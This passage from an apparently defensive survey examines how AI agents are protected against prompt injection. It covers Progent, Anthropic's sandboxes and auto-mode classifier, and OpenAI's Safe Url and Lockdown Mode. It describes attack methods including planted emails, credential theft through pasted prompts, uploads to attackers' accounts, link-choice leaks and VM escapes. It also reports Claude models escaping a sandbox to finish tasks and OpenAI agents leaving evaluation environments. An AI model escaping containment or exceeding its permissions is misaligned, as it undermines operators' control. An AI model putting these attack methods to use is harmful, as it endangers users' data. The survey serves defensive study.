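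Progent reduced attack success to below 6 percent in every test, but the share of tasks completed fell by 3 to 47 percentage points. The first and last tests used the same model, so the difference between them probably comes from the tasks. AgentDyn's tasks involve an average of 33 tools and 7 steps, compared with 20 tools and 3.5 steps in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues found that the rule writer misjudged which tools a task would need, and that these errors accumulated until the rules blocked almost every useful tool. Blocking those tools also limits what an attacker can do, which makes the 1.7 percent attack success rate less impressive.

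In Yu and colleagues' test, 16 of 288 attacks succeeded, all on tasks where the user had not named the payee's account. Nine exploited a request to pay a bill "like last month". The rule writer could not determine from this which account to allow, so it did not restrict the recipient, and the attacker's account passed the check. CaMeL has a similar problem when the user doesn't give Bob's address.

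Yu and colleagues' own system takes its rules from an organisation's written policy instead of the user's request. For banking, its main rule allows payments only to accounts the user named or that appear in the transaction history. No money reached the attacker, and the agent completed 70.8 percent of its tasks when not under attack. It completed fewer with Progent, but the difference is not statistically significant with only 16 tasks.

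### Separating the reader from the sender

A simpler kind of permission sets no conditions on a tool call's arguments. The agent that reads strangers' text gets no dangerous tools, and a second agent has them instead. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, March 2026) reports a test of this design at the security company Trend Micro, using the open-source agent platform OpenClaw. A reader agent opened the emails and could only store a summary. An actor agent could send email but saw only the summary. In the full version, the reader also had to write its summary as a structured message, with fixed fields for the sender, subject, content and requested actions.

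The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, Microsoft's public contest. Cheng and Tsao started with 22,899 different texts that had succeeded in the contest and tried them on a single agent built on GPT-5 Mini. They kept the 649 that made it send an unauthorised email, and tested the defences on those:

- Structured messages alone, with a single agent, left 92 successful attacks, or 14.18 percent.
- Separate agents alone left two, or 0.31 percent.
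- Both together left none.

The undefended rate is 100 percent only because of how the researchers chose the sample. Across all 22,899 texts, it was 2.83 percent, so these figures cannot be compared with Progent's.

Testing only texts that have just succeeded also makes any defence look more effective than it is. Models do not always respond the same way twice, so some of the 649 might have failed on a second try with no defence at all. Cheng and Tsao give no results for a second undefended run, but the minimum expected number of repeat successes can be calculated. If all 22,899 texts had been equally likely to work, 2.83 percent of the 649, or about 18, would have succeeded again. If some texts were more reliable than others, the expected number would be higher. Two successes is well below 18, so separating the agents probably helped.

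The hard limit applies only to the reader, which cannot send email whatever it reads. The actor can send email, and content from the attacks reached 63.7 percent of the summaries in the full version. A filter checked the summaries for suspicious content but blocked nothing, so that the researchers could measure how much got past the reader. The actor therefore often saw attack content without acting on it, which depends on the model's behaviour rather than a hard limit. Willison's dual-model pattern is stricter because the model with the tools never sees free text from the quarantined model.

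The contestants had written their texts to fool a single agent. Nobody tried to write one that would still influence the actor after being summarised. Cheng and Tsao also did not measure how many legitimate tasks the pair of agents could complete, so the effect of the separation on legitimate work is unknown.

### Tools that appear only when needed

The actor in that design holds the sending tool from start to finish. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes withholding each dangerous tool until the task needs it and a trusted source has authorised its use. The method, called risk-aware causal gating, relies on a description of what information each tool needs, what it produces and how risky it is. At each step, software works out a route from what the agent has so far to the user's goal, and offers only the next tool on that route. A risky tool also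 needs authorisation, such as confirmation of the recipient.

If a user wants a summary of Dana's email about the budget, the agent never gets the tools for sending or deleting mail. If the user wants a reply sent, the agent gets the sending tool only at the last step, after the software has confirmed the recipient from verified metadata. If no trusted source can confirm the recipient, the software keeps the tool hidden and requests help.

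The software chooses the route with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus λ times the total risk. Low-risk tools count as 0, medium-risk tools as 1 and high-risk tools as 4, and the operator sets λ. At the default of 2, a high-risk tool adds 8 to the score, so the software will take up to seven extra safe steps to avoid it. At 0.5, it chose risky shortcuts, then stopped because it had no authorisation to use them. Half of the tasks that needed an authorised action then failed.

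Progent leaves `send_money` on the agent's list of tools and blocks calls that violate its conditions. The agent can try again with different arguments, so an attacker could still exploit a gap in those conditions. Withholding the tool avoids this problem, but only if the software rejects any call to a hidden tool, since a model might still call it by name.

Withholding a tool also removes a choice that models often make badly. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that most of them sometimes picked a more powerful tool than they needed, especially after another tool had failed. A refused call might also lead a model to pick a more powerful tool. However, a refused call leaves a trace in the logs, while hiding a tool may not.

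Iyer and Babu tested the method on a benchmark they wrote themselves. When the software chose tools by need but ignored risk, 25 percent of attacks succeeded, and with risk-aware gating none did. All seven commercially hosted models gave the same result because of the benchmark's design. Of its 80 tasks, 20 offered a dangerous shortcut, and the attacks worked on exactly those. When the attacker could forge the authorisation, the success rate returned to 25 percent. The method therefore depends on trustworthy confirmations, just as CaMeL and FIDES depend on correct labels.

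### Permitted actions with plausible arguments

Risk-aware gating does not check how the agent uses a tool once the tool is available. Progent checks the arguments, but only against its rules. The rent rule allows any payment to the landlord of up to £1,000, so planted text could raise the rent from £950 to £1,000. Unless someone tightens the rule after the first payment, the text could also make the agent pay twice, because each payment satisfies the rule on its own. *SOK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, calls this "argument injection", where the agent uses the right tool with valid credentials but the attacker has influenced the arguments.

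Yu and colleagues observed such payments in their own test. In 8 of the 288 attacks, the agent responded to the planted text by making a payment the user had not requested to someone already in the account's transaction history, which the rules allowed. AgentDojo did not count these as successful attacks because the money did not reach the attacker's account, so the reported attack success rate was zero. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks.

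Shi and colleagues left a related kind of harm out of their AgentDojo score. They removed two attacks that persuade the agent to choose a different, legitimate hotel. They reasoned that an attacker who controls a hotel's listing could change the facts in it, and a person would not notice either. This is a sensible limit on what a permission check should have to stop, but the 1.0 percent does not cover attacks on the agent's choices.

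Stricter rules would stop some of these actions, but also legitimate ones. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill whose account number appears only in the bill. Progent allowed payment to the attacker's account three times on this task. Yu and colleagues' rule blocked the attacker every time, but it also blocked payment of the real bill.

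## How Anthropic contains Claude in three products

Rules about arguments suit a tool like `send_money`, but a coding agent's main tool runs commands, which vary too much for such rules. Anthropic instead limits the environment where Claude runs them, and does so differently in three products: claude.ai, a chat assistant that can also write and run code; Claude Code, a coding agent that works on a developer's own computer; and Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work.

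Anthropic described the three designs, and several of their failures, in May 2026. It argues that training keeps lowering the chance that an agent goes wrong, but the damage the agent could do grows with each new permission. By that May, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Limits on an agent's environment also help when there is no attacker, because Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

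### Three environments

The table combines that account with Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Cowork on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Sandbox on the developer's computer | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| What they can reach | Files in the session | Most files to read, the project folder to write, approved domains | Folders the user connects, approved domains |
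| Where the user's credentials sit | Outside the container | On the same computer, often readable | In the computer's password store, outside the virtual machine |
| Who grants exceptions | Administrators, for network access | The developer, or a classifier in auto mode | The user, for folders; administrators, for folders and network access |
| Main cost | No lasting workspace | Interruptions and set-up | Slow start, and security tools cannot see inside |

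In claude.ai, the container mainly protects Anthropic's servers and isolates customers from each other, because Claude's code never runs on the user's computer. Ordinary containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine that hosts them, so a flaw in the kernel could let code escape. Anthropic adds gVisor, a layer that handles most of the code's kernel requests instead of passing them to the host. According to Anthropic's deployment guide, malicious code would have to break gVisor first. The drawbacks are that Claude cannot work on a project on the user's laptop and that its files disappear when the session ends.

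Claude Code needs access to the user's laptop, where its sandbox uses restrictions built into macOS and Linux. These apply to a command and every program it starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the sandbox in October 2025, explains why the sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it could read, and an agent that could change any file could alter the system to get network access.

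By default, commands can read nearly every file on the computer, so the network limit is often the only thing that stops them from sending out stored keys. Traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, and when a command needs a new domain, the developer decides whether to allow it. The developer can also let a command run outside the sandbox, which some common tools require. Administrators can switch off both kinds of exception. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, so administrators may want to change that setting too.

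Anthropic does not expect Cowork's users to judge commands, so Cowork relies on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, rather than on their approval. The machine can access the folders that the user connects and a folder of Claude's settings. The user's passwords stay outside it, and it receives only a limited token for the session. A hijacked agent could still damage the connected folders, so Cowork can open a folder as read-only, or let Claude write to it but not delete from it.

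The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, and no component outside it could lift a restriction. Claude Code has such a component, and a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can get it to run a command outside the sandbox. But Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent loop out and left only code execution inside. Anthropic says the effect on security is minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code. That is fair for code, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the agent's file edits and web fetches now run directly on the computer, where only the application's own permission checks limit them.

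By October 2026, Cowork ran by default in temporary sandboxes on Anthropic's servers, much as claude.ai does, rather than locally. Anthropic's servers call the user's connected services from outside the sandbox, so the tokens for those services never enter it.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code launched without a sandbox. It could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Its users are mostly developers, who can judge a command if they read it, but within weeks Anthropic saw signs that many were not reading the commands. Users approved about 93 percent of the requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each, an effect called approval fatigue.

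A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports better evidence from a controlled study of 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in an artificial project and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers at work may do better. But the lower refusal rate later in sessions is consistent with fatigue.

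The same article reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests in everyday use. However, they rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed, so they can be critical when decisions are larger and less frequent. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without approval, often one broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

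The sandbox cut permission requests by 84 percent in Anthropic's internal use. Anthropic has not reported whether developers read the remaining requests more carefully, or how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. The sandbox improves safety through the boundary itself, which applies no matter how little attention the developer pays.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt Claude more often while it works. This lets them save their attention for when the agent goes off course. Anthropic doubts that this kind of supervision will remain enough, because commands are getting harder to follow and users are starting to run several agents at once.

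### Auto mode

When a command needs something outside the sandbox, the sandbox cannot determine whether the command should run. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a model-based check that makes this decision in place of the user. Since August, it has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that only read run without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder, since version control keeps the earlier text. A classifier checks everything else, including commands and web requests. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt, and then reasons at length about anything it flagged. If it blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user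 has to decide.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations, which might bias it toward approval, or tool results, which might contain an injection. A separate probe scans those results and warns Claude about suspicious text. If the agent tries to delete a job that the user did not name, the classifier cannot determine from its limited input whether the agent looked up the job's name or guessed it.

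The second stage mostly reduces false alarms. The quick check alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of overeager ones, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user asked for. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4 percent, but misses rose to 17 percent, which gives the 83 percent catch rate. The miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

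In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to tidy up a proposed change, and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but each attempt made the classifier worse overall.

Later results are better, but they come from different tests and so don't form a trend. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases before and after Anthropic strengthened it. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, and the classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. In another commissioned test, no injection succeeded with auto mode on, but almost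 none succeeded against the same models without it, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Nobody assigned users to either mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain some of the gap.

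Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from an outside test, in which auto mode missed 81 percent of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. One reason was that edits inside the project skip the classifier.

Auto mode is a reasonable replacement for a user who approves every request without checking it, but a poor substitute for a careful reviewer. Anthropic takes a similar view and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

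According to Anthropic's documentation, when a sandboxed command needs access to a new domain in auto mode, the classifier reviews the request instead of the developer. The proxy still enforces the list of allowed domains, but the classifier, which is a guardrail, can add to it. An organisation that wants a fixed boundary has to set the list centrally and block everything else.

### Project settings that took effect too early

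A shared software project can include settings for Claude Code, some of which make it run commands automatically. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there, but it used to read some of the folder's settings before asking. A developer who downloaded a stranger's project to review it could therefore run the stranger's commands just by starting Claude Code. Anthropic says three of the reports it received between mid-2025 and January 2026 involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything.

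*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws in project settings that the security company Check Point reported between July and October 2025. In the first, commands ran after the user agreed to trust the folder, although the wording of the question suggested that they would need separate permission. The second let commands run while the question was still on the screen. The third sent the user's Anthropic API key, a secret that identifies an account, to an outsider's server before the user could answer. A stolen key could expose a whole team's files. Anthropic fixed the flaws in August, September and December, and Check Point published them in February 2026.

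The attacks exploited the assumption that a file on the developer's own computer is safe to act on. The trust question failed to stop them because it came too late or did not make clear what a "yes" would permit. Training Claude to resist injections could not have helped, because ordinary program code read the settings and acted on them. Anthropic now delays reading and running project settings until the user accepts. This gives users a real choice, but it still depends on their judgement, which approval fatigue can weaken.

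### Instructions supplied by the user

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested whether an attacker could gain access through an employee. The researcher emailed a colleague an ordinary-looking request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine steps, the prompt told Claude to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because every run used the same prompt, the result doesn't show how often such prompts succeed in general.

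The attack abused Claude's trust in its user. Defences against indirect injection look for text that diverts the agent from the user's request, but here the theft was part of the request. Anthropic says that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. Some contractors would surely have questioned a step that sent credentials to a stranger, but a model cannot reliably detect when its user is repeating someone else's words.

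Anthropic concludes that only limits in the environment could have stopped the theft. A network rule would have blocked the transfer no matter who asked for it, and a file rule could have kept the credentials out of reach. The sandbox's default settings provide the network protection more dependably than the file protection.

By August, Anthropic had added a guardrail that a user's request cannot override. Anthropic says auto mode's classifier should never approve sending code or secrets outside, and that a user who wants to do so must leave auto mode or run the command personally. This answers the objection that nothing in the request looked abnormal, because the rule applies to the action, whatever the user requested. But the classifier still has to recognise the action, and in the earlier test it missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

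After the test, staff shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, then realised that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Data sent through an approved domain

Cowork's virtual machine could contact only approved domains, including Anthropic's, which Cowork needs to function. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could exploit this access. Text planted in a document made Claude upload the user's confidential files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The egress proxy allowed the upload because the destination was Anthropic. Cowork did not ask the user for approval at any point during the attack.

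PromptArmor demonstrated the theft on Claude Haiku, a small model. It also used the same gap to take customer records through Opus 4.5, which resists prompt injection better. Johann Rehberger had reported the gap in claude.ai before Cowork existed. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

The virtual machine had worked as designed. The mistake was in the rule, which treated the domain as a single destination even though it offers several functions. Anthropic's servers both answer questions and store files for any account holder, so allowing the domain also allowed uploads to every account on it. Anthropic now treats each entry on such a list as granting capabilities. Microsoft's browser policy had the same kind of flaw in EchoLeak.

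Anthropic fixed the rule by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that ties requests to the session. It intercepts traffic to Anthropic's servers and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that machine. If planted text supplies the attacker's key, the proxy rejects the request even though its destination is allowed. The check has to happen in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request and would accept the attacker's key as valid. The proxy also removes options that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

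The web version of Claude Code protects code repositories in a similar way. According to Anthropic, the sandbox holds a credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks, for example, that Claude is sending changes to the branch the user chose, and only then attaches the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub.

Such a check covers only the service someone wrote it for. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub's can let data leave. Claude Code's standard proxy also relies on the domain name a program gives, and does not decrypt the traffic to confirm it. Organisations can install a proxy that decrypts traffic, but they then have to manage the certificates needed for decryption, and the proxy still needs rules for what each service may do.

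### Old components and new ones

Anthropic's main lesson from these failures is to be wary of custom components. The egress proxy it built for Cowork failed, while its virtual machines, gVisor and the operating systems' restrictions were dependable. These older tools have been attacked and repaired for years.

Claude Code's network filter, another custom component, fits this pattern. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two flaws in it. The first, fixed in November 2025, made a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic allow all of it. The second, present from the sandbox's release in October 2025 until the end of March 2026, let code reach unapproved servers. Aonan Guan, who reported the second flaw, complained that Anthropic had not told Claude Code's users about either. Anthropic replied that it had found and fixed the second flaw before it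 received Guan's report.

But mature isolation failed too, two months after Anthropic's account. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* reports that researchers at Accomplish AI escaped Cowork's virtual machine in July 2026 and could read files across the host Mac, including cloud credentials. They combined a flaw in the mature Linux kernel with the way Cowork shared the Mac's files. Anthropic had said in May that nothing outside the connected folders and Claude's settings was visible from inside the virtual machine. It closed the researchers' report without a direct fix, though the next version ran in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem. People who still run Cowork locally have to strengthen the settings themselves.

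An agent can also probe a boundary when no attacker is involved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents at OpenAI got out of supposedly isolated evaluation environments in July 2026.

### What security staff cannot see

Companies often install software on employees' computers to detect intrusions. When security teams tried Cowork, they found that this software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, since the barrier that contains Claude also blocks monitoring from outside. The software cannot monitor cloud sessions either, because they do not run on the company's computers.

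Anthropic offers event logs instead. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* listed Cowork's activity as missing from audit logs and from the service companies use for compliance records. By October, the compliance service covered it. Logs help with an investigation, but Anthropic concedes that exporting them after the fact is not live monitoring. A company that must monitor its computers continuously may have to accept a weaker boundary or not use the product.

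### Connections that go around the boundary

The sandbox in Claude Code confines only the commands Claude runs. It does not contain the tools that read and edit files, or the local programs that connect Claude to other services through the Model Context Protocol. When Claude operates the screen, it uses the developer's real desktop. Separate permission checks cover these tools, but anyone who hears that Claude Code "runs in a sandbox" could easily assume that the sandbox contains them too. Developers can get fuller protection by running the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

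Cowork's move to the cloud has a similar exception. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, a cloud session can still use the desktop application, when it is open and connected, to reach local folders, the browser, local connection programs and the screen. An administrator can disable the local connection programs on company computers.

A connector also brings in text that nobody has checked. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its directory, but a trustworthy GitHub connector will still deliver a malicious file from a stranger's project. A remote connector can also change after the user approves it, whereas a developer can inspect a local one and keep it at the same version. Anthropic recommends testing connectors from outside its directory with fake data first.

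Least privilege applies to connectors too, since an agent that can only read a database can be used safely in many more places than one that can also change it. Anthropic also has a small, fast model inspect what tools return before Claude reads it. This slows the agent down and will miss some attacks, but Anthropic prefers it to searching the logs later, because if a planted instruction made Claude send data through a connector it is allowed to use, the log would show only a successful, authorised request.

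## Limits on links and web actions in ChatGPT and Chrome

A sandbox protects the computer that an agent runs on, but a browsing agent can do most of its damage in the user's online accounts. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel for a conference. The agent has to find the dates in the user's email, compare hotels and their reviews on the open web, and book through an account where the user is already signed in. This requires reading pages written by strangers, and one of those pages could hijack the agent. Even if the browser isolates code well, the hijacked agent could still send payments and messages from the user's accounts.

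OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, and Google's Chrome both offer agents that work like this. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test with a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent followed the email's instructions and sent the chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI found the attack using a model trained to search for such weaknesses, then trained the agent on that model's findings. This training is a guardrail, and OpenAI doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully solved.

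### Why filters end up judging lies

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that prompt injection attacks have changed. Early attacks were direct commands on a web page, which newer models are less likely to obey. The most effective ones now resemble social engineering, in which a con artist persuades someone to do something harmful by making it seem reasonable.

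OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like a colleague's follow-up on a restructuring project. It mixed ordinary chores with a request to send an employee's details to an outside address, and claimed that the assistant already had permission. The attack relied on the assistant trusting both the email's apparent origin and the claim of permission. It worked 50 percent of the time in testing, but that figure is for one email and one very broad request, in which the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source on a new-employee process.

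A filter that reads this email has to determine whether the restructuring is real and whether the outside address belongs to the company. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and says such filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks. Aim's researchers had exploited the same weakness in the EchoLeak attack. Missing context is less of a problem for safety training, because the agent at least has the user's request. OpenAI says most of the attempts it knows of to steal data from ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses.

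OpenAI uses customer service as a model for limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. A company that lets its staff give refunds expects some customers to lie to or threaten them. It gives the staff rules, but its software also caps how much they can refund to one customer. The cap works even when an employee believes a lie. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a person in the agent's position would have, and to build those.

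A cap limits the size of a mistake, but an action within the cap can still be inappropriate. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that tries to renew a software subscription that is about to lapse. The vendor and the amount are both within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract. OpenAI recommends a separate approval for new commitments like this one. It also warns companies never to rely only on an advisory check, such as a second model's review, to prevent something that must not happen automatically.

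### Sources and sinks

OpenAI decides where to put the limits using source-sink analysis, an established method in software security. A source is any point where an attacker can influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the hotel task, the sources include reviews, listings and incoming email. The sinks include loading a web address, submitting a form and making a payment. A developer traces the paths from sources to sinks and puts a control on each path. The control can be placed at the sink, which removes the need to recognise which review is hostile.

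In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) defines the trifecta as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into sending the private data out, so Willison advises people who mix tools from different makers to avoid the combination entirely. He also distrusts products that promise to catch 95 percent of attacks, because that rate is unacceptable in web security.

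The trifecta covers only data theft, so it would not have ruled out the resignation letter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, it says, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

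Changing state means altering something, such as by deleting a file or making a payment. An agent that needs all three properties should not work without supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule for covering more than theft, but soon added a correction noting that A and C can be harmful together even without B. For example, an agent with no private data could still vandalise a public web page after reading planted text. An exception for that pair would fix the rule but make it less simple.

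### One hotel booking under both rules

The hotel booking needs all three properties, but Meta's rule allows an agent to do part of the job with two. The user could type in the dates and let the agent compare hotels in a browser that is not signed in to anything, which requires only A and C. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* gives similar advice for holiday research in Atlas. A signed-out browser works well for the search, but the agent then has no account to book with.

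In Meta's example, a travel assistant can search the web (A) and use the traveller's private information (B). Meta restricts C by requiring a person to confirm every reservation or payment and by letting the assistant visit only addresses that trusted sources return, not ones it has composed itself. Willison's rule would prohibit an agent with unrestricted web access from doing the full task, whereas Meta's allows the task up to the point where a person must confirm.

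Meta also describes a one-way switch during a session, in which the agent browses the web first and loses its outside connection before it opens anything private. This doesn't work here because the agent has to read the dates in the private email before it can check which hotels have rooms.

Confirmation would let an attentive user catch a wrong date or price, but it wouldn't reveal that a planted review had influenced the choice of hotel. Approval fatigue also makes confirmation less dependable.

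Bowley objects in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people underestimate how much work these limits rule out. Private data includes invoices, customer records and source code, and untrusted content includes supplier documents and customers' emails. An agent that handles a supplier's query needs both, plus a way to reply. Meta concedes that some highly sought-after uses don't fit its rule, such as a background process that cannot stop to ask a person. It is researching whether other models could supervise agents instead, which would put a guardrail where the rule now requires a person.

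The objection holds for removing a whole capability, but a developer can also just restrict one. Willison writes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the route for sending data out is generally the easiest part of the trifecta to cut. OpenAI's Safe Url restricts one such route while still letting the agent browse.

### How Safe Url checks a link

In EchoLeak, the stolen data left inside an image's web address. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) at eBay tested this kind of leak by planting text in the titles and snippets of link previews. Their agent, which ran on a small open model, leaked data in about 89 percent of 480 runs. Current commercial models would probably leak less often. However, checks on the agent's final answer missed 95 percent of the successful leaks, and a better model would not solve that problem, because the data leaves in the request and the answer can look harmless.

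Lists of trusted sites are not enough either. The security company Tenable (2025) found that an earlier OpenAI link check always allowed Bing's domain, even though links in Bing's search results redirect to other sites. According to Willison, Salesforce's agent could load images from a domain whose registration had expired, and researchers were able to register it. A strict list also blocks many harmless sites, and OpenAI worries that the warnings would cause approval fatigue.

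OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how Safe Url checks the exact address instead of the site:

1. A crawler records addresses it finds on the public web. It has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If it is there, the agent loads it without asking.
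4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation. The user can then decide whether to open it.

An address that was public independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's data. OpenAI's March article describes Safe Url as detecting when information from a conversation would go to a third party, but the check in these steps treats every unknown address as suspect instead of looking for secrets. Persuasive text therefore can't change the result. Harmless addresses also fail if they are unknown. A hotel's home page would probably load, but its page of rooms for the user's dates may have an address that no crawler has seen.

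Safe Url covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks. For small applications that ChatGPT builds or runs, OpenAI instead uses a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent. OpenAI doesn't report in its two articles how many leaks Safe Url has stopped or how often it interrupts harmless work.

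### What still gets through

An agent can reveal information through its choice of pages, even if every address is public. OpenAI's technical paper on Safe Url acknowledges this gap, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. By the same arithmetic as for the restricted answers in FIDES, a choice among 1,024 indexed pages can convey up to ten bits. Two visits allow 1,024², or slightly more than a million, combinations, so they could convey a six-digit security code.

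Rehberger suggests storing pages for a few minutes or preventing the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. Either measure would hinder an attacker with few indexed pages, but not one with a large site. The gap matters most for short secrets, since leaking a whole document would take a great many visits.

Claude's chat assistant had a similar gap. It could open only exact addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul had used a site's links to learn a user's name, home city and employer from the sequence of links Claude followed. The attack worked because the rule treated links on any opened page as safe, even if the page was hostile. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on the pages it opens, which is a stricter limit than Safe Url's and makes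 browsing less flexible.

Rehberger also warns that a check protects only the features that use it. An earlier version of the check was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps. Safe Url's guarantee covers only data in the address an agent fetches. It does not cover text that an agent types into a form on a hostile page or make the page's content trustworthy.

### Lockdown Mode

People who handle sensitive data can turn on Lockdown Mode, which switches off most outbound routes. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced the setting in February 2026 for its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reported that it was available on all plans by June. The setting is optional, and OpenAI says most people don't need it.

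According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, the setting has these effects:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images from the web | ChatGPT may not retrieve or display them |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Network access for code written in Canvas | The user cannot approve it |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off, but the user can still upload files |
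| Apps on personal and small-business accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Apps in managed workspaces | The administrator decides |
| Memory, file uploads and conversation sharing | No change |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | No change to network access |

A stored page can still contain an injection that leads to a wrong answer, but reading it sends nothing to the attacker's server. The hotel booking would be impossible in this mode because agent mode is off.

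In a managed workspace, the protection depends heavily on which apps the administrator allows. OpenAI rates an app's ability to change things as high-risk if an outsider might see the result. For example, posting to a public page would send data out just as an email would. Reading from a trusted app is less risky, although it can supply the private data an attacker wants. Users with personal accounts can switch the mode off for a single chat.

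Willison approves of Lockdown Mode because its restrictions do not depend on a model's judgement, but adds that its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly stop a determined attacker. That inference seems fair, because Safe Url narrows one route by default while Lockdown Mode closes several, and OpenAI would have little reason to offer Lockdown Mode if the defaults were enough for everyone.

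Lockdown Mode works by closing known routes by which data can leave, so it fails if its designers overlook one. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had bypassed the mode with HTML pop-ups and reached a user's entire chat history. Brinsa (2026), in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*, attributes the finding to Check Point and says the data left through a convenience feature that the mode did not restrict. OpenAI has patched the flaw.

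### Chrome's agent

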